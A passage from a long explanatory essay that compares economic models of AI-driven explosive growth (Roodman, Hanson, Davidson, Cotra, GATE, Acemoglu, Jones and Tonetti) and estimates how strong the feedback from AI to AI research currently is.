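growth rate = s × (output)^B

and added random shocks. He estimated B, which is the feedback exponent minus 1, at about 0.55. A shock in this model has lasting effects. A plague lowers output, which lowers the growth rate, which lowers output in every later century. When Roodman ran the fitted model twenty times from 10,000 BC, one history exploded before 3000 BC, while others had not exploded by AD 5000.

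Starting from 2019, the model's median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Davidson used the model to estimate the first year in which output would grow by more than 30%, and got a median of 2043. Under the model, the probability that output never explodes is negligible. These results are so precise because they assume that the model's equation is correct. Roodman's range includes the randomness of history and uncertainty about the equation's parameters but, as he acknowledges, not the chance that the equation is wrong.

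He checked the equation by fitting it to the data before each date and comparing the forecast with what happened next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the simulated paths, and the four values since 1990 were all low. The model underestimated the Industrial Revolution and then overestimated recent growth, whereas the errors of a model with the right shape would be scattered at random. On the trend line that reaches infinity in 2047, output would have been growing by about 6.4% a year in 2019. Actual output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing by an average of 3.7% a year.

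Roodman doesn't believe in the infinity, but he takes it seriously as a sign that the economy is unstable. He thinks AI is the most plausible route to another explosion in growth. Instability can also cause a decline, and when he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his simulated boom ended in a collapse.

### Hanson's growth modes

The same history can look like a few sudden jumps instead of one long acceleration. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) divides it into growth modes, each with a steady doubling time. Hanson estimates that world output doubled about every 224,000 years under foraging, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Growth was about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming.

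After another jump of similar size, output would double every 9 to 16 days. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson wrote that such a change could come within the next century. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year, so it would soon reach physical limits. Hanson made the same point about a much slower mode. Even with a doubling time of two years, twenty doublings would take only forty years, and no earlier mode had lasted for that many doublings.

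This forecast extrapolates from two past jumps without a causal mechanism, which is why it did poorly in Armstrong's test of whether a different history would have changed the forecast. It also fits recent growth poorly. World output took 19 years to double before 2019, three times as long as Hanson's doubling time for the industrial mode, so replacing the smooth curve with separate modes doesn't explain the slowdown.

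### How good are the ancient figures?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argued that nobody knows enough about early growth to tell whether it accelerated steadily or in a few jumps. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose 1978 atlas supplied most of Kremer's data, admitted that their early figures were hypothetical. In a passage that Roodman quotes, they joked that they had not often "pulled numbers out of the sky."

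The other long-run series are less independent than they look. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), the economic historian Angus Maddison drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones for his population estimates before 1500. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, took early population figures from Kremer. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in DeLong's series speeds up roughly in line with the size of the economy. Hanson explains that DeLong had no direct income data for much of history and inferred income from population growth, using a relation observed between about 1850 and 1950. DeLong's output figures therefore partly repeat the population figures, so the AI Impacts finding is not fully independent confirmation of Kremer.

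A single number shows how fragile the early acceleration is. Kremer's main source puts the world's population in the year 1 at 170 million. In an appendix he also lists estimates by the demographer John Durand, with a midpoint of 300 million for that year. Starting from 4 million people in 10,000 BC, the two sources imply these growth rates:

| Source | Year 1 | Year 1500 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to 1 | Yearly growth, 1 to 1500 |
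|---|---|---|---|---|
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 425 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| Durand | 300 million | 510 million | 0.043% | 0.035% |

Growth sped up by more than half according to the first source but slowed down according to the second. Durand's figures still support Kremer's overall result because growth rose so much after 1500, but everyone agrees on that rise. Kremer's theory differs from others in implying that the acceleration began thousands of years earlier.

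Garfinkel used Kremer's population data up to 1700 to estimate the exponent that Roodman calls B, and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean exponential growth, but excludes 1, the value in Kremer's simple model. He gives this result little weight because he considers the data too poor to support or refute a theory. The archaeological data he found more trustworthy show separate bursts of growth in different regions, each around the time intensive farming is thought to have begun there.

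Garfinkel also doubts that the number of inventors explains enough of past growth. Before 1700, farmers increased output mainly by clearing land, spreading crops and animals, and making small improvements through practice. After 1500, the one-time spread of maize and potatoes from the Americas probably let populations elsewhere grow. He argues that a version of Kremer's model in which ideas become slightly harder to find, taken literally, implies that eight billion hunter-gatherers on a larger Earth would soon innovate much faster than people do today. He admits that this stretches the theory unfairly. Roodman replied that economists include institutions and culture in "technology", and that a larger population can also try out more of those.

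Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied to Garfinkel in a comment on the essay. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use, but he thought that removing them hurts both sides and leaves a forecaster with the data after 1500, when growth clearly accelerated over several centuries. He added that three separate exponentials fit that period badly and need more parameters. Garfinkel replied that he wouldn't expect a clean exponential in the middle of a transition. He thought foraging, farming and industrial societies look so different that a single equation for all three would be surprising.

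Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim. Growth is hyperbolic whenever B is above zero, so the model can still reach infinity in a finite time even if B is below 1. But he accepted that growth may have come in bursts, as the surprises in his own test suggest.

The dispute affects the date of another acceleration more than its probability. Garfinkel thinks that someone who believes in two past jumps could reasonably put the odds of at least one more above 50%, depending on their starting assumptions. According to Cold Takes, a forecast based on growth modes would probably still give explosive growth this century a good chance. Without a continuous curve, however, the record gives no reason to favour 2047 over 2100 or 2300.

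### Why the acceleration stopped

Davidson tried to explain the earlier acceleration and the recent steady growth with one theory. In Roodman's data, the growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%, and Davidson calls growth above that level *explosive*. But output per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up.

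His explanation depends on which inputs are *accumulable*, meaning that more output leads to more of them. In a farming economy, more output meant more food and therefore more people, along with more tools and ideas. From about 1880, the demographic transition broke the link from output to population in developed countries, so labour was no longer accumulable, although capital still was.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth is hyperbolic only if the sum of the ratio λ/β, which measures the return to research, and the elasticities of all accumulable inputs exceeds 1. The next table applies this condition using their ratio of 0.32 for the American economy and Nordhaus's elasticities of 0.6 for labour and 0.2 for capital.

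| Economy | Accumulable inputs | Sum | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before about 1880 | people and capital | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.32 = 1.12 | hyperbolic |
| Since about 1880 | capital | 0.2 + 0.32 = 0.52 | not hyperbolic |
| AI replaces all labour | AI workers and capital | 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.32 = 1.12 | hyperbolic |

Modern values are a doubtful guide to a farming economy, where land mattered more. If land's elasticity is one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, people and capital together have the remaining two thirds. The sum in the first row is then 0.99, so growth is not quite hyperbolic. Garfinkel similarly found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. The last row is less affected by this problem because it concerns a future economy, but it assumes that AI can do every job and that research by AI has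 the same returns as research by people.

The acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became much harder to find in the twentieth century. Davidson used several growth models to compare this explanation with the demographic transition. In these models, growth would have kept accelerating if the population had kept responding to output, despite the diminishing returns that economists have measured. If birth rates had fallen, the acceleration would have stopped even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. He concluded that the demographic transition was the more important cause, although this comparison depends on how accurate the models are.

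The theory also has to explain why growth since 1900 has been so steady. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth is the explanation. It kept the research workforce expanding, which Charles Jones's 1995 equation requires for steady growth.

In his simplest AI scenario, a company announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, at lower cost. These robots need not be superintelligent. The economy could then use its output to build more of them, and some would do research. This would restart the old loop, with AI systems in place of children.

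Davidson put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at more than 10%. He estimated a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently capable AI would arrive in time, and a chance of more than one third that explosive growth would occur if it did. These figures date from 2021, and the first would probably be higher today. In the survey of economists that he cites, every expert was at least 90% confident that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. However, the survey reminded them only of growth since 1900 and did not mention AI.

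Davidson didn't accept that 30% annual growth is impossible merely because it has never happened, since growth of 0.3% and 3% was once unprecedented too. He found other objections more persuasive, including that tasks AI can't do, regulation, mining or slow physical experiments might hold growth back. Nordhaus had looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic statistics and found none, which Davidson took as a reason to doubt that it would come within about twenty years.

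If AI does not replace workers, the same theory predicts a slowdown. The United Nations expects population growth to fall sharply this century, and fewer new people means fewer new researchers. Davidson therefore thinks growth in output per person is more likely to fall from 2% than to stay there, so extending the trend of the last 120 years could be too optimistic.

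## How do economic models reach dates and growth rates, and why do they disagree?

Davidson's 2021 theory implies that growth would speed up again if AI could do every job, but it doesn't predict when AI will be able to. To get a date, a forecaster must also estimate how much computing power such an AI would need and how soon someone will pay for it. Researchers at Open Philanthropy and Epoch AI have built three models that do this, and each later model replaces some of the previous model's fixed trends with equations. Academic economists use many of the same equations, yet some expect AI to add only a few per cent to output by 2040.

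### From a brain to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated when someone would be able to train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world at least about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a lower bar than superintelligence. Her *biological anchors* method uses comparisons with living things, such as the amount of computation in a human brain, to estimate how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms. The estimate also depends on how long the AI has to work on each training example, which could be a few seconds or several months.

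Three trends lead from that requirement to a date. As Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy describes them, computer hardware and AI algorithms each become twice as efficient every 2.5 years, while spending on the largest training run grows by only 3% a year once it has reached about $200 billion. Effective compute then grows by

1.32 × 1.32 × 1.03 = 1.79 times a year

or tenfold in just under four years.

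A rough calculation shows how this produces a date. Davidson's median requirement, from the same distribution that Cotra used, is 10^36 operations. In *GATE* (2025), the most recent of the three models, a dollar's worth of AI chips performs about 10^18 operations a year, so $200 billion of chips would perform 2 × 10^29. Suppose a company had spent that much on one training run in 2025, when algorithms on Cotra's trend were four times as efficient as in 2020. The run would have been equivalent to 8 × 10^29 operations with 2020 algorithms, and the requirement is 1.25 million times larger. At growth of 1.79-fold a year, closing that gap takes 24 years, which gives a date of 2049, compared with Cotra's median of 2053.

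A tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by only four years, but the requirement could be wrong by much more. Assuming a month of thinking per example instead of ten seconds multiplies it by about 100,000, which adds twenty years. The assumed pace of progress matters almost as much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computation a dollar buys is now growing 4.5-fold each year because of better hardware and algorithms. At that pace the gap in the example closes in nine years, in 2034, even if spending never rises above $200 billion. Cotra's own 2022 update moved her date earlier, to 2040 according to *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026).

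### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's calculation, the pace of progress doesn't depend on how much of the work AI can already do. Davidson made it depend on this, and asked how long it would take to get from AI that can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year.

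Davidson first estimated the gap between the two, measured as an increase in training. Some data suggest that a brain 10% larger comes with about five more IQ points. If every further 10% added another five, an extrapolation he calls heroic, a brain ten times as large would gain about 120 points, which seems enough to close the gap. An AI model ten times as large might need a hundred times as much training. The gap looks larger judging by language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two more jumps of that size might be necessary, or a 90,000-fold increase. He settled on 10,000-fold and considered anything from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold plausible.

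The speed of the crossing depends on research and investment. Davidson fitted an equation like Jones's to past data and found that each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, hardware efficiency doubles about five times. For algorithms, the equivalent figure is 1.25 doublings. In his model, companies and governments "wake up" when AI can automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and they then raise their spending much faster. AI also takes over a growing share of tasks in research and the wider economy, so the same number of people achieve more. If AI automates half of all tasks, output rises between twofold and eightfold, depending on how many AI systems are running.

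| Version of the calculation | Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple sum with rising human investment only | 8 years |
| Full model without AI automation | 12 years |
| Full model with AI automation | 5 years |
| Median of many runs with varied parameters | 3 years |

The full model is slower than the simple sum until AI starts to help, because it includes more bottlenecks. AI automation then cuts the time by more than half. The last reduction, from five years to three, comes mostly from excluding the slowest combinations of uncertain values, since the distance to AGI can't be very long if AGI is easy to train. The simulation also allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5. Davidson then adjusted the distribution by eye for delays and sudden breakthroughs that the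 model leaves out. His median stayed at three years, but the slowest tenth now took more than 20 years.

Many people, including Scott Alexander, had called this kind of gradual path a "slow takeoff", but his Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* calls the name a mistake. AI can improve without a sudden jump and still go from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to all of it within one term of a government.

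Davidson used Cotra's distribution for the requirement and got a median date of 2043 for full automation of cognitive work, ten years earlier than hers. He attributes about six of those years to help from AI before AGI and about two to faster growth in spending. On Cotra's trends, a requirement about 30 times lower would also bring the date forward by six years. The feedback therefore affects the date of AGI less than the uncertainty about the requirement does, but it greatly affects how fast the last stage goes.

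Davidson expects superintelligence less than a year after AGI, mainly because AGI would increase the research effort on algorithms more than tenfold, when their efficiency already doubles about once a year. How much faster progress would become depends on the exponent λ in Jones's equation, which relates research effort to the speed of progress. If progress is proportional to effort, ten times the effort brings ten doublings in a year, or a thousandfold gain. If λ is 0.4, a value that *GATE* takes from work on the chess program Stockfish, progress is only 2.5 times as fast and the gain in a year is 5.7-fold. Elsewhere in his model, Davidson cautiously assumes that algorithms for AGI double in efficiency only every 2.5 years, which, with the same λ, reduces the gain to twofold. These figures are too low because effort would keep growing during the year, but given the smaller gains, someone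 could accept his date for AGI and still expect superintelligence several years later.

### An economy that chooses its investment

Davidson guessed how fast spending would grow after the wake-up, based partly on wartime weapons production and on American defence and space research after the Second World War. GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, instead calculates spending by modelling an imaginary planner who divides each year's output between consumption, chips, research on hardware and algorithms, and other capital. The planner chooses the split that gives people the most benefit from consumption over the long run, counting each year's benefit 5% less than the previous year's.

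The model has three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute. In the second, training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute left over for running AI determines how many "digital workers" do them. The two uses of compute can partly replace each other. In one of the paper's examples, running a model for up to a hundred times as long improves its abilities as much as ten times as much training. The third module combines human workers, digital workers and capital into output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

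Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that in GATE's default run, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks, and by more than 30% a year when it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to slow growth more. Aghion and colleagues found that growth can't explode while people still do some essential tasks. The two results are compatible because GATE's economy is moving quickly towards full automation. The digital workforce grows very fast, and people move to the tasks that remain.

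One parameter in GATE sets how strictly tasks limit one another. Its default is the midpoint of a range of published estimates, and users can vary it widely. If AI does unlimited work on a third of all tasks and nobody changes jobs, the combined labour of people and machines rises 1.9-fold at the default value, 7.6-fold at the least strict setting and only 8% at the strictest. Potlogea and Ho nevertheless report that a large acceleration usually still occurs in the first five years with much stricter bottlenecks.

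They also added three factors that could slow growth. Developers may capture only part of the value of their research, investors may doubt that AI will ever do more than 30% of tasks, and workers may be unable to change jobs. With all three included, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, similar to the fastest growth of the East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

These results all assume that AI can eventually do every task, given enough effective compute. The model's announcement, Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), states this assumption and another, that digital workers can do physical jobs without robots. The version with doubtful investors still assumes full automation, since their doubts always turn out to be wrong. However, GATE also assumes that technology outside AI never improves, which rules out one route to explosive growth. Letting it improve could lead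 to hyperbolic growth and unlimited future consumption, which would make the planner's best choice hard to calculate.

### Twenty-five trillion dollars

The planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of gross world product. Potlogea and Ho explain that this much could be worthwhile because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their jobs would produce a large part of that value. If the investment brought full automation forward by one year, it might pay for itself.

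Nobody invested anything close to this. Epoch AI's announcement describes compute investment of 10% of world output as a 50-fold increase, so the actual level in early 2025 was about 0.2%, or roughly $220 billion. Investment then grew quickly. A chart by the investment company Vanguard shows AI investment up by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP in the fourth year of the boom, ahead of its December 2025 forecast. Even if that rise applied to the whole world economy, it would come to about $1.2 trillion a year, a twentieth of the planner's figure.

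Potlogea and Ho don't claim to know why actual investment in AI is so far below the model's figure. AI companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, but adding this to the model hardly changes its figure for 2025. Adding doubtful investors as well lowers the figure to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual investment. Investors may also expect regulation or special taxes, or worry about the cost of robots for physical work. They may dislike unfamiliar risks or copy one another. Potlogea and Ho accept that the model could be wrong in ways that investors can see, but they still treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

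That may be right as advice to investors, but it doesn't make the forecast more credible. Investment drives growth in GATE, so an economy that invests a twentieth as much will take longer to reach the same level of automation. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves consider extremely unlikely. They recommend the model for qualitative lessons, the most useful of which is probably that growth could accelerate well before AI can do everything. The model also doesn't calculate wages, prices or interest rates, so it can't be tested against real data on them.

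### Less than 1% in ten years

The economist Daron Acemoglu reaches a very different result in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI". He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will take over by the average cost saving on those tasks, and estimates that AI will raise productivity by less than 1% in ten years. Output can rise a little more than productivity if firms also invest more. Potlogea and Ho report his forecast that AI will raise American GDP by less than 2% over the decade.

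The method is easy to follow with round numbers. Suppose that current AI could help with 20% of all work, that using it would pay for a quarter of this work within ten years, and that it would cut the cost of that part by 15%. The gain in productivity is

0.20 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0075

or 0.75% over the decade. Multiplying by the task's share makes sense because a saving can't matter more to the economy than the thing on which people save. If bread makes up 1% of spending and becomes 15% cheaper, people can afford about 0.15% more of everything.

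The calculation is a good guide to how a given AI system affects a given set of tasks, but it is much less reliable as a forecast, because both the share and the saving will depend on how capable AI becomes. If AI were cost-effective for half of all work and saved 60% of the cost, the same multiplication would give 30%. The multiplication is also an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less accurate as the numbers grow. Growiec and Prettner argue that the logic of gradual task replacement no longer holds if AI also does research, because this creates feedback, or if it surpasses people at tasks of every level of difficulty. Acemoglu's method therefore shows that systems which do a small part of the work a bit more cheaply won't cause faster growth, but it can't rule out faster growth altogether.

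### Similar bottlenecks, different speeds

Charles Jones also expects small effects at first, but his model includes the research feedback. Balsinde (2026), in a summary of a seminar on the model, uses software to explain why the early effects would be small. If current software tasks became infinitely productive tomorrow, output would rise by only about 2%, because all other tasks would stay as slow as before. In his essay on weak links, *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, while nobody has become 100 million times as productive. But he considers it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed up economic growth.

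According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones accepts very rapid growth in AI capabilities but still expects only modest effects on the whole economy in the medium term.

The model he built with Christopher Tonetti can produce very different futures. A seminar page from Markus' Academy, an economics webinar series, gives the main result as explosive growth after a delay of about 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes figures from their paper in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion is perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, which assumes something like Moore's law in every task.

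Coey attributes the split between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links, but Davidson and GATE include weak links too. The three models can be compared by their elasticity of substitution between tasks. The last column shows how far output from the tasks could rise if AI did unlimited work on half of them and all workers moved to the other half.

| Model | Elasticity of substitution | Largest gain from automating half the tasks |
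|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 0.67 | 8-fold |
| GATE | 0.61 | 5.8-fold |
| Jones and Tonetti, with an estimate they cite | 0.5 | 4-fold |

Davidson's bottlenecks are looser than Jones and Tonetti's, but only enough to double the possible gain. That can't explain why one model has the economy 4% larger after 15 years while another has it growing by 20% a year. Most of the difference must come from how quickly AI takes over tasks and how many AI workers the economy builds to do them. If AI takes over half of the tasks in ten years, even a fourfold gain means average growth of about 15% a year, but if that takes a century, the same gain adds 1.4% a year.

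Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones on this point and expects earlier automation to bring growth of at least 30% by 2040. A research review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) likewise contrasts Jones and Tonetti with a newer model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can become infinite despite bottlenecks if task automation advances quickly enough.

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, the slides for their paper, Jones and Tonetti (2026) base their view of automation on historical changes, such as those from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs and tractors, and from human welders to robots. They assume that the tasks firms automate next are, on average, those with the highest labour costs. They also find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, so productivity at a task grows faster once machines take it over.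 This record is much better evidence than a guess about a wake-up, but it comes from machines that engineers had to design for one task at a time. If one AI system can learn thousands of tasks from the same training, forecasts based on the past pace of automation will be too slow.

### Minds or tools

These disagreements partly reflect different ideas of where innovation comes from. Some people think individual cognitive ability is by far the main limit on technological progress. On this view, once machines think better than people in enough areas, they can improve themselves, and the economy might double within months or weeks. Yudkowsky's engineers running on ever faster chips are an example. Other people think progress comes from a whole economy of tools and institutions, in which human thinking is important but only one input among many. Better tools already help make the next generation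 of tools, so civilisation has been improving itself for centuries. These people expect AI to continue the process at roughly the usual pace, even after it surpasses people at most kinds of thinking.

History gives the second view some support. People had brains much like ours 20,000 years ago, and in some groups they may have been 15 to 20% larger than today's average. Since then, culture and tools have changed far more than brains have. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic and memory for decades, and physicists and mathematicians depend on them. Yet average world economic growth fell from more than 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. World output has also risen closely in step with energy use, and better software alone can't expand the energy supply.

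This evidence doesn't settle what would happen if machines could do all the thinking. If brains hardly changed, they can't explain why progress sped up, but we can't infer much from that about the effect of much better brains. The fall in growth since the 1960s also has other explanations, including slower population growth and the weak-link tasks that computers left to people. The evidence counts mainly against the idea that superhuman ability in a few areas is enough for an explosion.

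The models mix both views. Davidson treats AI as a replacement for human thinking, which makes acceleration likely, but he also includes machines and equipment that AI can't replace. He thinks unlimited AGI with no additional machinery might raise output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold, though he calls these numbers a wild guess. They matter a great deal for superintelligence, because AI research may depend less on physical equipment than the whole economy does. Someone who sees innovation as a product of the whole economy can accept that superintelligence will arrive early and still doubt that it will transform the economy quickly.

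### Hanson's long wait

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson takes almost the reverse position. His median date for human-level AI is about 2150, and he is fairly sure that it won't arrive within thirty years. But he expects the economy to double every few months once AI can do human work as cheaply as people.

His main evidence for the late date is income. Far more of the world's income goes to workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. AI's share has long been tiny and has grown very slowly, and he would start to worry about AI displacing people when it became large. Income is a sensible measure because it reflects what AI contributes rather than how impressive its demonstrations are, but it could give a late warning. If AI's share started at 0.1% and doubled every year, it would be only about 6% after six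 years and would pass 50% in the ninth.

In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson forecast a wait of at least a century, based on the pace of progress that AI researchers had reported in their own areas. He dismissed their more direct forecasts of about 50 years. People surveyed about when most people would lose their jobs had given much later dates than those asked when computers could do nearly everything, so he trusted neither answer.

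Hanson also argued that AI progress comes in many small steps. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single breakthrough that could come at any time, there is a 0.5% chance of it next year. If it needs thousands of small advances, good and bad luck even out, and it will take close to 200 years. As evidence, he pointed to steam locomotives, whose best performance rose fairly smoothly, and to research papers, where the most cited ones receive only a small share of all citations. This is a good reason not to expect superintelligence without warning. It doesn't show that the wait will be long, because progress can be both smooth and very fast, as it has been for effective compute.

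In 2019 Hanson saw nothing to distinguish the AI boom from earlier ones, each of which had produced impressive demonstrations. Vanguard's figures are some evidence that this boom is different, at least in the amount of money behind it. However, they reflect what investors hope for, so they don't address Hanson's test, which is what customers pay for.

His forecast of very fast growth rests on a simple calculation. A typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. If factories run by AI could make everything that factories need, including the AI, the economy could double in that time. Human workers prevent this now because they take decades to grow up. GATE's starting figures of about $450 trillion for the world's capital and $110 trillion for its yearly output suggest that the calculation is too optimistic for an economy like today's. At that rate, replacing all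 the capital would take roughly four years even if nobody consumed anything. Houses, roads and power lines take much longer to pay for themselves than factories do, so an AI economy could double every few months only if it did without most of them.

### What goes in and what comes out

The less a model's equations add to the inputs someone has chosen, the more its result is an assumption. In Cotra's model they add very little. The model reaches a date by dividing the gap between the computing power required and the computing power available by the speed at which that gap is closing. She chose both the gap and the speed, so the model mainly makes a judgement about computing requirements consistent with a judgement about trends. It is useful because critics can change one number and see the effect, but more decimal places or biological comparisons wouldn't make the date more certain.

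Davidson's equations add more, because they give a result that few people could have worked out in their heads. With the investment growth he assumes and a distance of 10,000-fold, AI automation shortens the last stage from 12 years to five. But the distance is a guess with a range of seven orders of magnitude, and the date of AGI still depends mostly on Cotra's requirement.

In GATE, an enormous investment in full automation is worthwhile because the model assumes that full automation is possible and faces no serious obstacle. If a user instead assumes that some tasks will always need people, spending trillions may no longer be justified. The acceleration before full automation is a more robust result, since it persisted after changes that Potlogea and Ho expected to stop it. Growiec and Prettner assume that hardware and energy won't run short after full automation, and that output will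 then grow about as fast as the stock of computing power, which they take to follow Moore's law. Their growth rate of 20 to 30% a year therefore comes directly from the historical rate of Moore's law.

Acemoglu's small estimate comes almost entirely from his assumption that AI will take over only a small share of tasks in ten years, and Hanson's distant date from his assumption that AI will keep progressing about as slowly as it has. Jones and Tonetti take more of their inputs from measurement than the others do, including decades of American data on how machines and people have improved. But neither the data nor the equations determine how fast AI will take over new tasks. Depending on the speed assumed, the same model gives an economy 4% larger by 2040 or one growing by 13% a year.

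## Can the feedback from AI to AI research be measured?

It is hard to measure how fast AI is taking over tasks across a whole economy, but it should be easier in AI research, because a few companies do most of the work and know what they spend on it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how strong the feedback is today, meaning how much a slight increase in the capability of AI systems improves the next ones. Their rough estimate implies that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would have to be for progress to keep speeding up by itself.

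They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as two of them explain in a note for METR, some people use it for any feedback from AI to its own development and others only for fully autonomous growth. Instead they look for *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute, don't grow. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this if ideas also became much harder to find.

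### Arrows and loops

Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram whose nodes are quantities. An arrow runs from each input to what it helps produce, and each arrow has an elasticity. One arrow runs from algorithmic efficiency to capability, because better algorithms yield a more capable model from the same computing power. Another runs from capability to the speed at which algorithms improve, because more capable models help researchers. These two arrows form a loop, since algorithmic improvements raise efficiency. A further arrow runs directly from efficiency to the speed of improvement, because progress may get harder as the algorithms get better.

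The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose 1% more efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability makes algorithms improve 1.2% faster. The loop has a strength of 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The strengths of separate loops add up. If the direct arrow from efficiency to improvement has an elasticity of 0.3, the total is 0.9, so 1% more efficiency makes improvement only 0.9% faster and the percentage growth rate falls. If the direct elasticity is 0.5, the total is 1.1 and the growth rate rises.

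Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires the loops to sum to more than 1. This total is the same quantity as the feedback exponent r in Jones's equation, except that it can change as AI improves. Forecasters can measure the total at one moment without knowing the full equation, which helps because nobody knows how intelligence turns into research.

The total could exceed 1 for a while and then drop. Suppose two processes each use half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, training efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI will probably help most where a computer can easily check the results.

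For similar reasons, they think narrow abilities, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad ones. The feedback loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI could accelerate its own development for some time and still fall short of superintelligence.

### Fifteen per cent a point

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and rearrange the condition into three factors:

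return to research × gain in research effort per point × points from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the ratio λ/β from Jones's equation, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If both grow steadily, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year, so a given capability takes a third as much training compute as the year before. As for research effort, the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues use threefold growth for both efficiency and effort, which gives a return of ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

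The third factor comes from Epoch AI's data on existing models. Scores on the index rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.72-fold, or 4.5 points per doubling. The calibration assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores by the same amount.

The remaining factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive. At this threshold, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, and the extra effort eventually doubles efficiency again.

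Cunningham and colleagues say they have "almost no evidence" on the actual gain per point, so they make a rough calculation. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, together with the coding agent Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and an influential one found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, its staff reported getting about four times as much done with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

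Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of 0.56, which is still a lot of feedback. If the elasticities stayed constant, algorithms would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as without AI's help, but only while companies kept adding researchers and chips.

### How small an error would reverse the verdict?

The loop would reach 1 if the estimate were too low by a factor of 1.8. The next table shows the result of changing one part of the calculation at a time.

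| Change to the calculation | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year instead of threefold | 1.18 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 0.47 |
| Staff get twice as much done with AI, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold gain came entirely from the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |
| The gain applies only to labour, at 41% of research spending | 0.23 |

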